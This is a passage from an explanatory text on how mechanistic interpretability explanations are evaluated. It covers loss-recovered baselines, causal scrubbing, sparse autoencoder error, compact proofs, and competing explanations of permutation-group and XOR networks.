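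Swaroop also found that the input weights of the trained ReLU networks were close to square waves, rather than the cosines Andrey Gromov had used in 2023 to build networks for modular addition. With 256 ReLU neurons, Gromov's design gets 97.9 per cent of answers right, so checking its accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

### Networks built as test cases

Researchers can also use a hand-built network to test their methods, whether or not it matches a trained one, because they know exactly how it works. If a method for finding circuits misses a part that the builder put there, its result is wrong.

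Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles short programs into transformer weights. The program specifies which steps the network carries out, and the compiler records where each step happens. Miller and colleagues found that, even with this information, the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method.

Compiled networks are also much tidier than trained ones. They typically keep each variable in its own set of activations, and most of their weights are zero, so a method that works on them may fail when one neuron serves several purposes. *InterpBench* (2024) tries to reduce this gap with semi-synthetic transformers. Gradient descent sets their weights, but training also makes chosen parts carry the variables of a known program and stops the other parts from affecting the output. Their weights look more like an ordinary network's, but the circuit is still known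 in advance.

Training these networks to have a known circuit also makes them unusual, because an ordinary model can spread a computation over many parts or keep spare copies of it. Good results on planted circuits may therefore not carry over to ordinary models.

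## How much of the model's performance is left unexplained?

A hand-built network can perform the same task as the trained network and still leave out much of what the trained network does. To measure what an explanation leaves out, researchers can replace some of the trained network's activations with the values the explanation predicts, run the rest as usual, and see how much the loss rises. If the rise is small enough, they call the explanation finished. But a rise of, say, 0.4 is hard to interpret on its own, and the usual way of converting it to a percentage can make a poor explanation look nearly complete.

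### Loss recovered

The percentage compares the explanation with a broken version of the network, usually the same network with those activations ablated:

loss recovered = (broken − explained) / (broken − full)

Each term is an average loss. A score of 100 per cent means that substituting the explanation does not increase the loss, and a score of zero means that it increases the loss as much as the ablation does. The formula has the same form as the normalised score F for circuits, and the score depends just as much on the choice of baseline.

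Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.4 when researchers substitute their explanation. The score then depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Loss of the baseline | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model with a whole layer set to zero | 11.0 | 95% |
| A model that sees only the previous token | 5.0 | 80% |
| A small trained language model | 3.5 | 20% |

These numbers are invented, but real scores shift in the same way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders' approximations of them. Their smallest autoencoder recovered 91.5 per cent of the loss against zero ablation and 87.6 per cent against mean ablation. Changing the baseline raised the unexplained share for the same autoencoder by almost half, from 8.5 to 12.4 per cent.

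### Why the last few per cent matter

Even when it is measured fairly, a score of 95 per cent can leave out the improvements that took most of the training computation. A language model's loss falls quickly at first, as the model learns which words are common and which tend to follow one another. Later improvements are smaller and take far more computation. In the example above, suppose that the last 0.4 reduction in loss, which is the missing 5 per cent, took nine-tenths of the training computation. With the explanation substituted, the model is then only as good as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

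Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found something similar with GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model from 2023. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from a layer near the end of the model. When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's output, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computation. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on a scale where setting the activations to zero scores 0 and leaving them unchanged scores 100. Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with training computation because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a very poor explanation can score well.

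The comparison gives the size of the loss in familiar terms, but it doesn't show which abilities are missing. GPT-4 with an imperfect copy of one layer may fail on different texts than a model that had less training.

Explanations may score highly partly because a small part of the network can produce the model's most likely predictions. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of each size that best approximates a language model's full output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the top of the probability distribution. An explanation of that part could predict the model's most likely next words without accounting for the probabilities of all the others.

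### Causal scrubbing

Researchers can substitute predicted values only when the explanation gives numbers, and many explanations are instead statements such as "this head checks whether the brackets match". Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to score these too. If a part of the network computes only one property of the input, researchers should be able to replace its activation with one from any other input that shares the property, without changing the model's performance.

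Take a network that receives three numbers and has to decide whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, a later part combines the results, and part C does nothing relevant. The test goes like this:

1. Choose an input on which to score the network, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. For part A, choose at random another input that gives the same answer to A's supposed question. The input (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also above 3.
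3. Do the same for part B. The input (1, 9, 2) will do, because 9 is above 3, like 6.
4. For part C, choose any input at all.
5. Run the network with these replacement activations and measure the loss against the right answer for the original input.
6. Repeat for many inputs and average the losses.

If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay the same. But if A really checks for numbers above 6, swapping 5 for 8 changes its activation, and over many swaps the loss should rise. In a deeper network, the procedure works back from the output and computes each replacement activation from other replacements earlier in the network.

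Ordinary resampling tests only the claim that C doesn't matter. Causal scrubbing also tests the claims about what A and B compute, and it simultaneously makes all the swaps the hypothesis allows. A more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps, so it has more ways to fail.

### Balanced brackets

Redwood's researchers first applied the test to a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 round brackets is balanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and, reading from right to left, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. From earlier work, they believed that two attention heads checked that the totals matched and a third checked the second condition.

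A score of 100 per cent means the network's loss is at its normal value of 0.0003, and a score of zero means the loss is 4.30, its value when the outputs are shuffled among the inputs.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the totals and a third checks the nesting | 88% |
| The first two heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 93% |
| The same, plus how the first two heads get their information | 88% |
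| The same as the second row, plus how the third head gets its information | 77% |
| The same as the fourth row, with a corrected account of an early head's attention | 84% |
| All of these claims together, as corrected | 72% |

The first hypothesis was wrong about what two of the three heads do, yet it scored 88 per cent because the wrong property differs from the right one only for strings that have equal totals but start with a closing bracket. The researchers could not have found the error from the score alone. They knew to correct it because they had plotted the heads' outputs.

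The correction in the fifth row concerns an early head that computes the proportion of opening brackets from each position to the end of the string. The head also pays some attention to earlier positions, which the researchers had assumed it ignores. Including this attention in the hypothesis raised the score by seven points.

At 72 per cent, the complete hypothesis sounds like a fair account of the network. But its loss was 1.22, and a rule that ignores the string does better. About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, and always giving "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent has a loss of 0.573. With that rule as the baseline, the hypothesis scores

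(0.573 − 1.22) / (0.573 − 0.0003)

which is about −113 per cent.

The negative score understates how good the explanation is. The network gives very confident answers, so each mistake after the swaps adds a lot to the loss. Its accuracy after the swaps was still 82 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced", so the hypothesis captures something real about the network. But the 72 per cent figure comes mostly from comparing the hypothesis with confident, shuffled answers.

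### Induction heads

The second test concerned induction heads, which help a language model repeat sequences it has already seen. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model reads as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and predicts it as the next token.

In the standard account, a first-layer head records at "ley" that the previous token was "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head uses that record to attend to "ley" and copies it. The induction head's query and value should therefore depend only on the tokens themselves, and its key only on the first-layer head's output.

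*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. On tokens where repetition is often useful, the model had a loss of 0.160. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on other texts raised the loss to 0.213. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 difference it recovered.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
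|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, but it doesn't matter how their attention varies with the text | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run exactly as in the original model for queries and keys | 91% |
| Three of those heads behave, for queries, as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

Testing the parts of the standard account separately showed where it failed. The claim about values recovered 90 per cent, the claim about keys 79 per cent and the claim about queries only 51 per cent. The induction heads apparently match sequences longer than a single token, and they use information from several first-layer heads.

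The researchers preferred the last hypothesis to the one that scored 91 per cent. Running four heads unchanged keeps the score high without explaining anything about them, just as running the whole model unchanged would score 100 per cent without explaining any of it. The last hypothesis scores five points lower but makes a claim about what three of the heads do.

The baseline loss of 0.213 is also unusually strict, because it comes from removing only the induction heads' contribution. With a baseline loss of 1.0, the standard account would have scored 96 per cent instead of 35.

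### What causal scrubbing can miss

A high score does not guarantee that a hypothesis is right, even with a good baseline. The test cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. The score can also be perfect when the swaps make the network better on some inputs and worse on others, if these changes cancel out in the average.

In Redwood Research's example from the indirect object task, the negative name mover heads lower the logit of the correct name, so a hypothesis that ignores them makes the remaining heads look more effective. This can hide that other useful parts are missing. Redwood suggested letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever the detail would change the score most. A researcher proposing a hypothesis in good faith would then have to include the negative heads from the start.

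One of the researchers later said they had been wrong to think they knew what a percentage of "loss explained" meant. A score of 95 per cent would have persuaded them, but they did not know whether the lower scores described explanations that were mostly right or useless. The team gave up interpretability research a few months after the work, partly because of these results.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

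For a large language model, researchers seldom have a hypothesis about every part. They often train a sparse autoencoder instead, to find features that later explanations can use. It approximates an activation x, a list of numbers, as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, each f is that feature's strength on the current input, and b is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary. The reconstruction error is x minus the approximation.

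A useless dictionary can easily have a small error. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could give every possible activation its own feature. Its error would be zero with only one feature active at a time, but it would just be a list of activations.

Even a small dictionary can reconstruct activations with no error and still be the wrong one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that vary along a single direction. The obvious dictionary has one feature pointing in that direction, but two features that lean away from it by the same angle on opposite sides can also reconstruct the activations exactly, because their sideways parts cancel. Any angle below 90 degrees works, so there are infinitely many dictionaries with no error.

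These dictionaries can also make ablation results misleading. If both features lean by 84 degrees, removing one causes about 23 times as much squared error as removing both, because nothing then cancels the sideways part of the remaining feature. A researcher might conclude that the removed feature matters a great deal to the model, when the damage comes from the autoencoder.

### Features missing from smaller dictionaries

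To find out what a larger dictionary adds, Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the smaller dictionary's error falls, the added feature supplies missing information, but if the error rises, the dictionary already contained that information, which is now counted twice.

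Trying every combination would take too long, so they used the angle between feature directions as a guide. They classed a feature as new if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Between the two smallest dictionaries, 657 (43 per cent) of the larger one's 1,536 features were new by this rule. Lin and Liu describe about a third of the larger dictionary's features as new. The share depends on which dictionaries researchers compare and where they set the threshold.

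One of the new features responds to the phrase "make sure". When this feature was active, the smaller autoencoder's squared error was 0.59 higher than when it was inactive, while the larger autoencoder's was only 0.29 higher. Part of the smaller autoencoder's error on these inputs therefore comes from failing to represent a specific piece of information.

Other features lower the error without adding anything new. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations and describe the blue square with just one. Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in GPT-2 small, including a feature for Albert Einstein that they could split into parts such as science, Germany and famous people. A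 larger dictionary's lower error therefore doesn't show how much more of the model it explains.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used learned features to trace how a language model produces a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* demonstrates the method on an 18-layer model. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLPs. It predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs using a small number of active features, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation.

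They then run the model on a single prompt and draw an attribution graph. The graph shows the direct effect of each input token and active feature on later features and the output logits, as it does in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source package for the method. It also contains error nodes, which represent the part of the MLPs' output that the transcoder did not predict.

With the error nodes included, the graph matches the model's output on that prompt exactly. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes supply whatever the explanation leaves out. The relevant measure is how much of the influence on the answer passes through the error nodes.

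Two scores measure this. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the input tokens rather than from error nodes. Suppose 80 per cent of the influence on an answer comes from one feature and 20 per cent from an error node, while the feature gets 75 per cent of its input from tokens and 25 per cent from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to the nodes that influence the answer most.

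Both scores miss some of what the graph leaves out. The method takes the attention patterns from the original run as given, so the graph can show that a head moved information from one word to another, but not why it attended to that word. No error node records this gap, so a graph could score 100 per cent and still leave out the step that a researcher most wanted to understand.

### Stopping at a fixed loss

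For their weight-sparse transformers, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues used a simpler rule, the fixed target loss of 0.15. Using the same target everywhere lets researchers compare circuit sizes across models, and they don't have to choose a broken baseline.

But the target describes how well the circuit performs, not how closely it resembles the model. On a task with two possible answers, guessing has a loss of 0.693. A circuit with a loss of 0.15 recovers 95 per cent of the full model's improvement over guessing if the model's loss is 0.12, but only 81 per cent if the model's loss is 0.02. Readers can't see this difference if a researcher reports only the target.

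An average of 0.15 can also hide severe failures on individual prompts. A circuit meets the target if it gives the right answer a probability of 86 per cent on every prompt, but also if it gives it 99 per cent on 19 prompts out of 20 and only 6 per cent on the last. The second circuit might be missing a part that the model needs for one kind of prompt.

### Noise or missing mechanism?

Every explanation leaves a residual, which may be noise that the network does not use or may contain a mechanism that the explanation missed. Work on modular addition provides an example of each. Nanda and colleagues' formula for the network's logits left out only variation that did not help its performance. Swaroop's simplified copies, however, probably left out the memorised answers.

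The most direct test is to swap the residual between inputs. If the residual is noise, the network should perform equally well with one from another input. In the bracket network, Redwood's researchers split the output of the early head that measures the proportion of opening brackets into the value their formula predicted and a residual, then took the residual from other strings. The score stayed at 88 per cent, which is good evidence that the residual did not matter for that route through the network.

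For sparse autoencoders, researchers have mostly looked for patterns in the error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the error from the original activation with a linear formula, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. They used three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The formula explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. It predicted the error's size better, typically explaining 70 to 95 per cent of the variance. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

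So the error is far from shapeless, but a predictable error can still be noise. If an activation contains random variation along some directions and the autoencoder ignores those directions, a linear formula can recover exactly what was ignored. Engels and colleagues therefore divided the error into the part their formula predicted and the part it didn't, and compared the two:

- As dictionaries grew, the predictable part shrank. In the middle layers, the other part stayed about the same size when the number of active features was fixed.
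- A new autoencoder trained on the predictable part left 54 per cent of its variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the other part. Its features were also slightly easier to interpret.
- Restoring either part to the model lowered the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

The first two results suggest that the predictable part contains more features that a larger dictionary could learn. The third shows that the model performs worse without the unpredictable part, which is a reason not to dismiss that part as noise. Engels and colleagues also tried a better way of choosing the active features, which reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the unpredictable part.

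The unexplained part might be information in a form that sparse autoencoders cannot capture. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that as variation is spread evenly over more and more directions, the share that an autoencoder with a fixed number of active features can recover shrinks toward zero. For example, if the variation is Gaussian and covers 1,000 directions, the 50 largest components hold about 28 per cent of it. The rest goes into the error, whether or not the model uses it. A single distinctive cue, such as a particular word, takes up only one direction, so the autoencoder recovers it easily. The features can therefore make the model seem to rely on simple cues when the more complicated part of its computation is in the error.

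Researchers have also tried to judge the error by how much it harms the model's performance. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's output hurt performance more than a random change of the same size, which suggested that the errors removed something important. But the difference disappeared when other researchers used random changes that pointed from one real activation towards another. As with loss recovered, the conclusion depended on the baseline, because a change in a completely random direction does unusually little harm and makes almost any realistic error look bad by comparison.

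Finally, the residual can look like noise on one kind of text and not on another. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a checkable condition under which a missing feature can stay in the error at the end of training, because no existing feature would reduce the training loss by absorbing some of it. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text violated this condition when run on computer code, and the clearest cases involved features that respond to whitespace. Spaces at the start of a line matter little in most prose, but in Python they determine which instructions belong together.

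## When two explanations fit the same network

Two competing explanations can both pass the usual tests. In 2023, a team trained small networks to combine reorderings of a list and reported the algorithm the networks had learned. A second team trained networks of the same design on the same task and reported a different algorithm. Both teams had evidence from the weights and ablations. A third team later found that each account described part of the same mechanism.

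### Combining permutations

A permutation is a way of reordering a list. Swapping the first two items of ABC and then the last two gives BAC and then BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB, so the order matters. One permutation followed by another is also a permutation, and every permutation can be undone. Mathematicians call a collection of operations with these two properties a group. The numbers in modular addition also form a group, so the networks that learned clock arithmetic were doing a special case of this task.

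Five items have 120 permutations. The network takes two of them and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in turn, for all 14,400 pairs. It has no attention. Each of its 128 neurons adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends on the second, then applies ReLU to the sum.

### Matrices or cosets?

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network turns permutations into matrices, which are square tables of numbers. A representation assigns each permutation a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The simplest useful one, the sign representation, assigns each permutation a single number, which is 1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does. The "standard" representation uses four-by-four matrices.

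The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix of the right answer.
3. For each possible answer, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes that answer, and add up the numbers on the diagonal.

Undoing the right answer returns every item to where it started, which makes the diagonal sum as large as possible. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which matches the formula Nanda and colleagues had found.

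In the main network, the sign and standard representations accounted for nearly all the variance in the embeddings and 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Seven neurons belonged to the sign representation and 119 to the standard one, and the other two were always off. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the standard representation's product from the neurons, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, above the 4.79 of random guessing. Replacing the neurons with exact matrix entries cut the loss by 70 per cent. The evidence for the multiplication itself was weaker, because the matrix of the combined permutation explained only 11.3 per cent of the variance in the standard neurons. Most of the rest reflected the two inputs separately.

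In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) said they "completely reverse engineer" the same kind of network. The only matrix multiplication they found was of the single numbers in the sign representation. They proposed that neurons test which coset the answer belongs to. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave the fifth item in place. Combining each member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move the item in place 5 to place 1.

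Take a neuron that tests for this move. Suppose the first permutation moves the item from place 5 to place j, and the second moves whatever is in place k to place 1. The combined permutation makes the move exactly when j and k are the same. The neuron gets these numbers from its two inputs:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if j is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
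| Number if k is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is 2(j − k), which is zero only when j = k. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is active in those cases. If either neuron is active, the combined permutation does not make the move. There are 25 possible moves from one place to another, and knowing which ones occur is enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

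In 228 networks trained on permutations of five or six items, over 99 per cent of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this.

Researchers cannot use the logits to decide between the two accounts. For the standard representation, the diagonal sum of a permutation's matrix is the number of items the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The matrix algorithm therefore scores each candidate by how many items the candidate puts in the same place as the right answer does. A network that counts the cosets shared by the candidate and the right answer gets the same score, apart from the constant. Stander and colleagues argued that, for reasons like this, most of the earlier evidence fits their account equally well.

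### How the neurons work together

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that each neuron belongs to a single representation and is also nearly constant on cosets. These two properties are connected because the matrices of the standard representation permute five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, just as the group's permutations rearrange five items. The numbers in the table above are the positions of such points along one direction.

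Neither earlier account described how the neurons combine. In the simplest version, the network has one neuron for each of the 25 moves, and an active neuron lowers the logit of every answer that includes its move. All five neurons for the right answer's moves are inactive, so its logit is not lowered. For a wrong answer, the five totals before ReLU are not all zero, but they add up to zero because every place appears once as j and once as k. At least one total is therefore positive, which lowers the wrong answer's logit. For example, if the wrong answer differs from the right one by swapping the items that the first permutation puts in places 1 and 4, two of the totals are 6 and −6, and ReLU keeps only the 6.

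This argument holds only if all 25 neurons use the same numbers for the places. The coset account does not require that, and it also leaves the output weights largely unspecified, so a network could fit the account and still give wrong answers.

The combined account also explains why networks in the first study learned the standard representation far more often than another one with matrices of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the standard representation needs five points and so 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and so 100 neurons, most of the 128 available.

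### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the account with a compact proof rather than relying on its neatness. A compact proof uses an explanation of a model to establish a formal lower bound on the model's accuracy without checking every input. An explanation counts as better if it gives a tighter bound, takes less computation, or both. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can grade a mechanistic explanation this way whatever method produced it.

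In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed the approach on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without any explanation of how the network works, but the computation is long.

The explanation is that the network's one attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by one makes the head attend to it about 3.4 times as strongly. Because the head averages what it copies, researchers could save work by proving that a network is right on an input whenever it is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers. They could save more by grouping numbers well below the largest, which get little attention, and assuming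 the worst about what the head copies from them.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

A false explanation can weaken the bound but can't invalidate it, because the proof assumes the worst case for the network wherever the explanation leaves something open. Better understanding can also tighten the bound without more computation. The 70.2 per cent in the last row depends on splitting some quantities into an average and a small remainder, which works because the explanation identifies parts that barely vary. Without the split, the bound falls to 34.9 per cent for about the same number of operations.

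The method's main weakness is that approximation errors add up. Suppose a proof ignores 100 errors of 0.01 each. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but if the proof cannot rule out that they all have the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues had this problem with the attention weights, which come from multiplying several matrices. The product was close to a simple pattern, but when they simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't accumulate. If so, a correct account of a larger model could still give a useless bound.

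### What the proofs found in the group networks

For the networks that combine permutations, the proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which its right answer beats every wrong one. In the combined account, all inputs have the same margin, so running the idealised network once is enough.
3. Work out the most by which the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones.
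4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must get them right.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

They did not write a separate proof for the matrix account, so the table compares only two of the three explanations. But they argue that the matrix account is incomplete because it does not explain how ReLU multiplies the matrices.

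The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent because it was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the neurons did not all use the same numbers for the places, and others lacked some of the necessary neurons. For the 55 networks without either fault, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. All 100 networks had both of the simpler properties, so the failed proofs revealed gaps that those properties did not.

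A guarantee of zero counts against an explanation much less than a high guarantee counts for it. In the coset proof, the idealised network ranked the right answer first, but the allowance for error was larger than the margin. A cleverer proof might have needed a smaller allowance. Researchers have to use judgement to turn an informal explanation into a proof, and they can do it badly. The result also depends on which quantity they choose to bound. Wu and colleagues could not get a meaningful bound on the loss, even for networks whose accuracy they could guarantee.

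### Interventions that could not tell the difference

Stander and colleagues had also tested their account by intervening on the networks, and every result was as they expected. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only smaller group inside the integers modulo 53 is the trivial one, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm.

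| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also lowered the loss in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had counted this improvement in favour of cosets because the matrix account did not predict it, but it also happens in a network without cosets. The interventions could have refuted the coset account and did not, but they gave little reason to prefer it to an alternative.

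### Tens of thousands of explanations for one logic gate

These networks had two published explanations because two teams had studied them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines how many explanations a near-exhaustive search would find. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one the evidence allows. The study used a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. For instance, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

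The researchers first tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. The usual score for this is interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers set a variable in the algorithm to the value it has on another input, patch in the network's matching activations from that input, and count how often the network and the algorithm then give the same output. With only two candidate algorithms, the search found 159 ways to place the variables on neurons with a perfect score, including some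 for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one labelled circuit.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so a false explanation can easily fit a network that computes it. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. A richer task may therefore rule out more of them. But the problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the test.

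### When any algorithm matches any network

Searches that start from an algorithm rely on a theory called causal abstraction. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the activations and the corresponding interventions on the variables have matching effects. The definition also permits nonlinear maps, but most researchers allow only linear ones, which amount to rotating the activations before reading off the variables.

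In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a limit, and under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, so the test can't distinguish between algorithms. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer can lead to every possible output. The activations then still identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from them and produce new activations that make the later layers give the required output. The match can hold because the map itself computes the algorithm, even if the network does something else.

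The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps for the indirect object task, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order both times. A non-linear map reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on new examples, even in untrained models with random weights. It also matched the algorithm to small trained models that cannot do the task, though less accurately. Linear maps came close to 100 per cent only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's ability at the task.

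Powerful maps sometimes failed. On a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, one of the three algorithms never scored much above chance (50 per cent). Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their map.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the empty result, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Researchers can therefore miss a real mechanism if they restrict the maps too much, or find one that isn't there if they restrict them too little. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how strict the limit should be.

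### Patching through a dormant pathway

Even a linear map can mislead researchers about how a network works. They often patch only a subspace of a component's activation, which is the part that lies along one or a few directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change a model's behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

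Suppose two numbers describe part of an activation, and later layers use only the second. On prompt A the numbers are (1, 0), and on prompt B they are (−1, 0). The second number is 0 on both prompts, so this part of the activation normally doesn't contribute to the difference between the two answers.

Now a researcher patches from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The rule is

patched activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B) · v

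where p_A and p_B measure how far each activation extends along v. Here they are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the difference is √2 and the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second number has changed from 0 to 1, and the later layers respond to it. If that response produces A's answer, the researcher might conclude that the direction v is where the model stores the difference between the prompts. In fact, half of the direction varies between the prompts but has no effect, and the other half has an effect but never normally varies.

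As a check, the researcher can remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, which leaves (0, 1). Neither activation has a component along (0, 1), so the patch no longer has any effect.

Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common in MLP layers, where changes along many directions have no effect on the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, they used gradient descent to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names in the indirect object task, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes very little. The same effect may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights that do not seem to store it. Subspace patching can also succeed. Makelov and colleagues found another direction that does carry the name positions, and confirmed this with further experiments on the mechanism.

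Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that the two halves of the misleading direction both carry real information and normally cancel out, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would then have to contain such a pair.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, whose search method Makelov and colleagues had used, replied in 2024. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, one of their arguments was that the explanations their method finds are still useful because they let researchers predict and control what the model does. This is a good defence if the aim is to steer a model, since the patch does change the answer. But researchers usually offer a mechanistic explanation as a description of what the model does when nobody intervenes, and the argument is a poor defence of that use.

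### Can both explanations be true?

Two explanations need not conflict. A network can have one correct description in terms of neurons and another in terms of an algorithm, and scientists often keep several accounts of the same thing for different purposes. For example, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions.

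The two explanations of the group networks were partly compatible. The claims that the neurons belong to one representation and that they are constant on cosets were both true, and together they led to a better account than either did alone. But the two teams had also disagreed about whether the network multiplies matrices, which is a question of fact about what the neurons compute. The XOR study counts two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same purpose and level of detail but name different algorithms or different places in the network. It found that most of its 45,543 labelled circuits were incompatible in this sense. Calling them different perspectives would not settle which one, if any, the network follows.

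### What researchers can do about a rival

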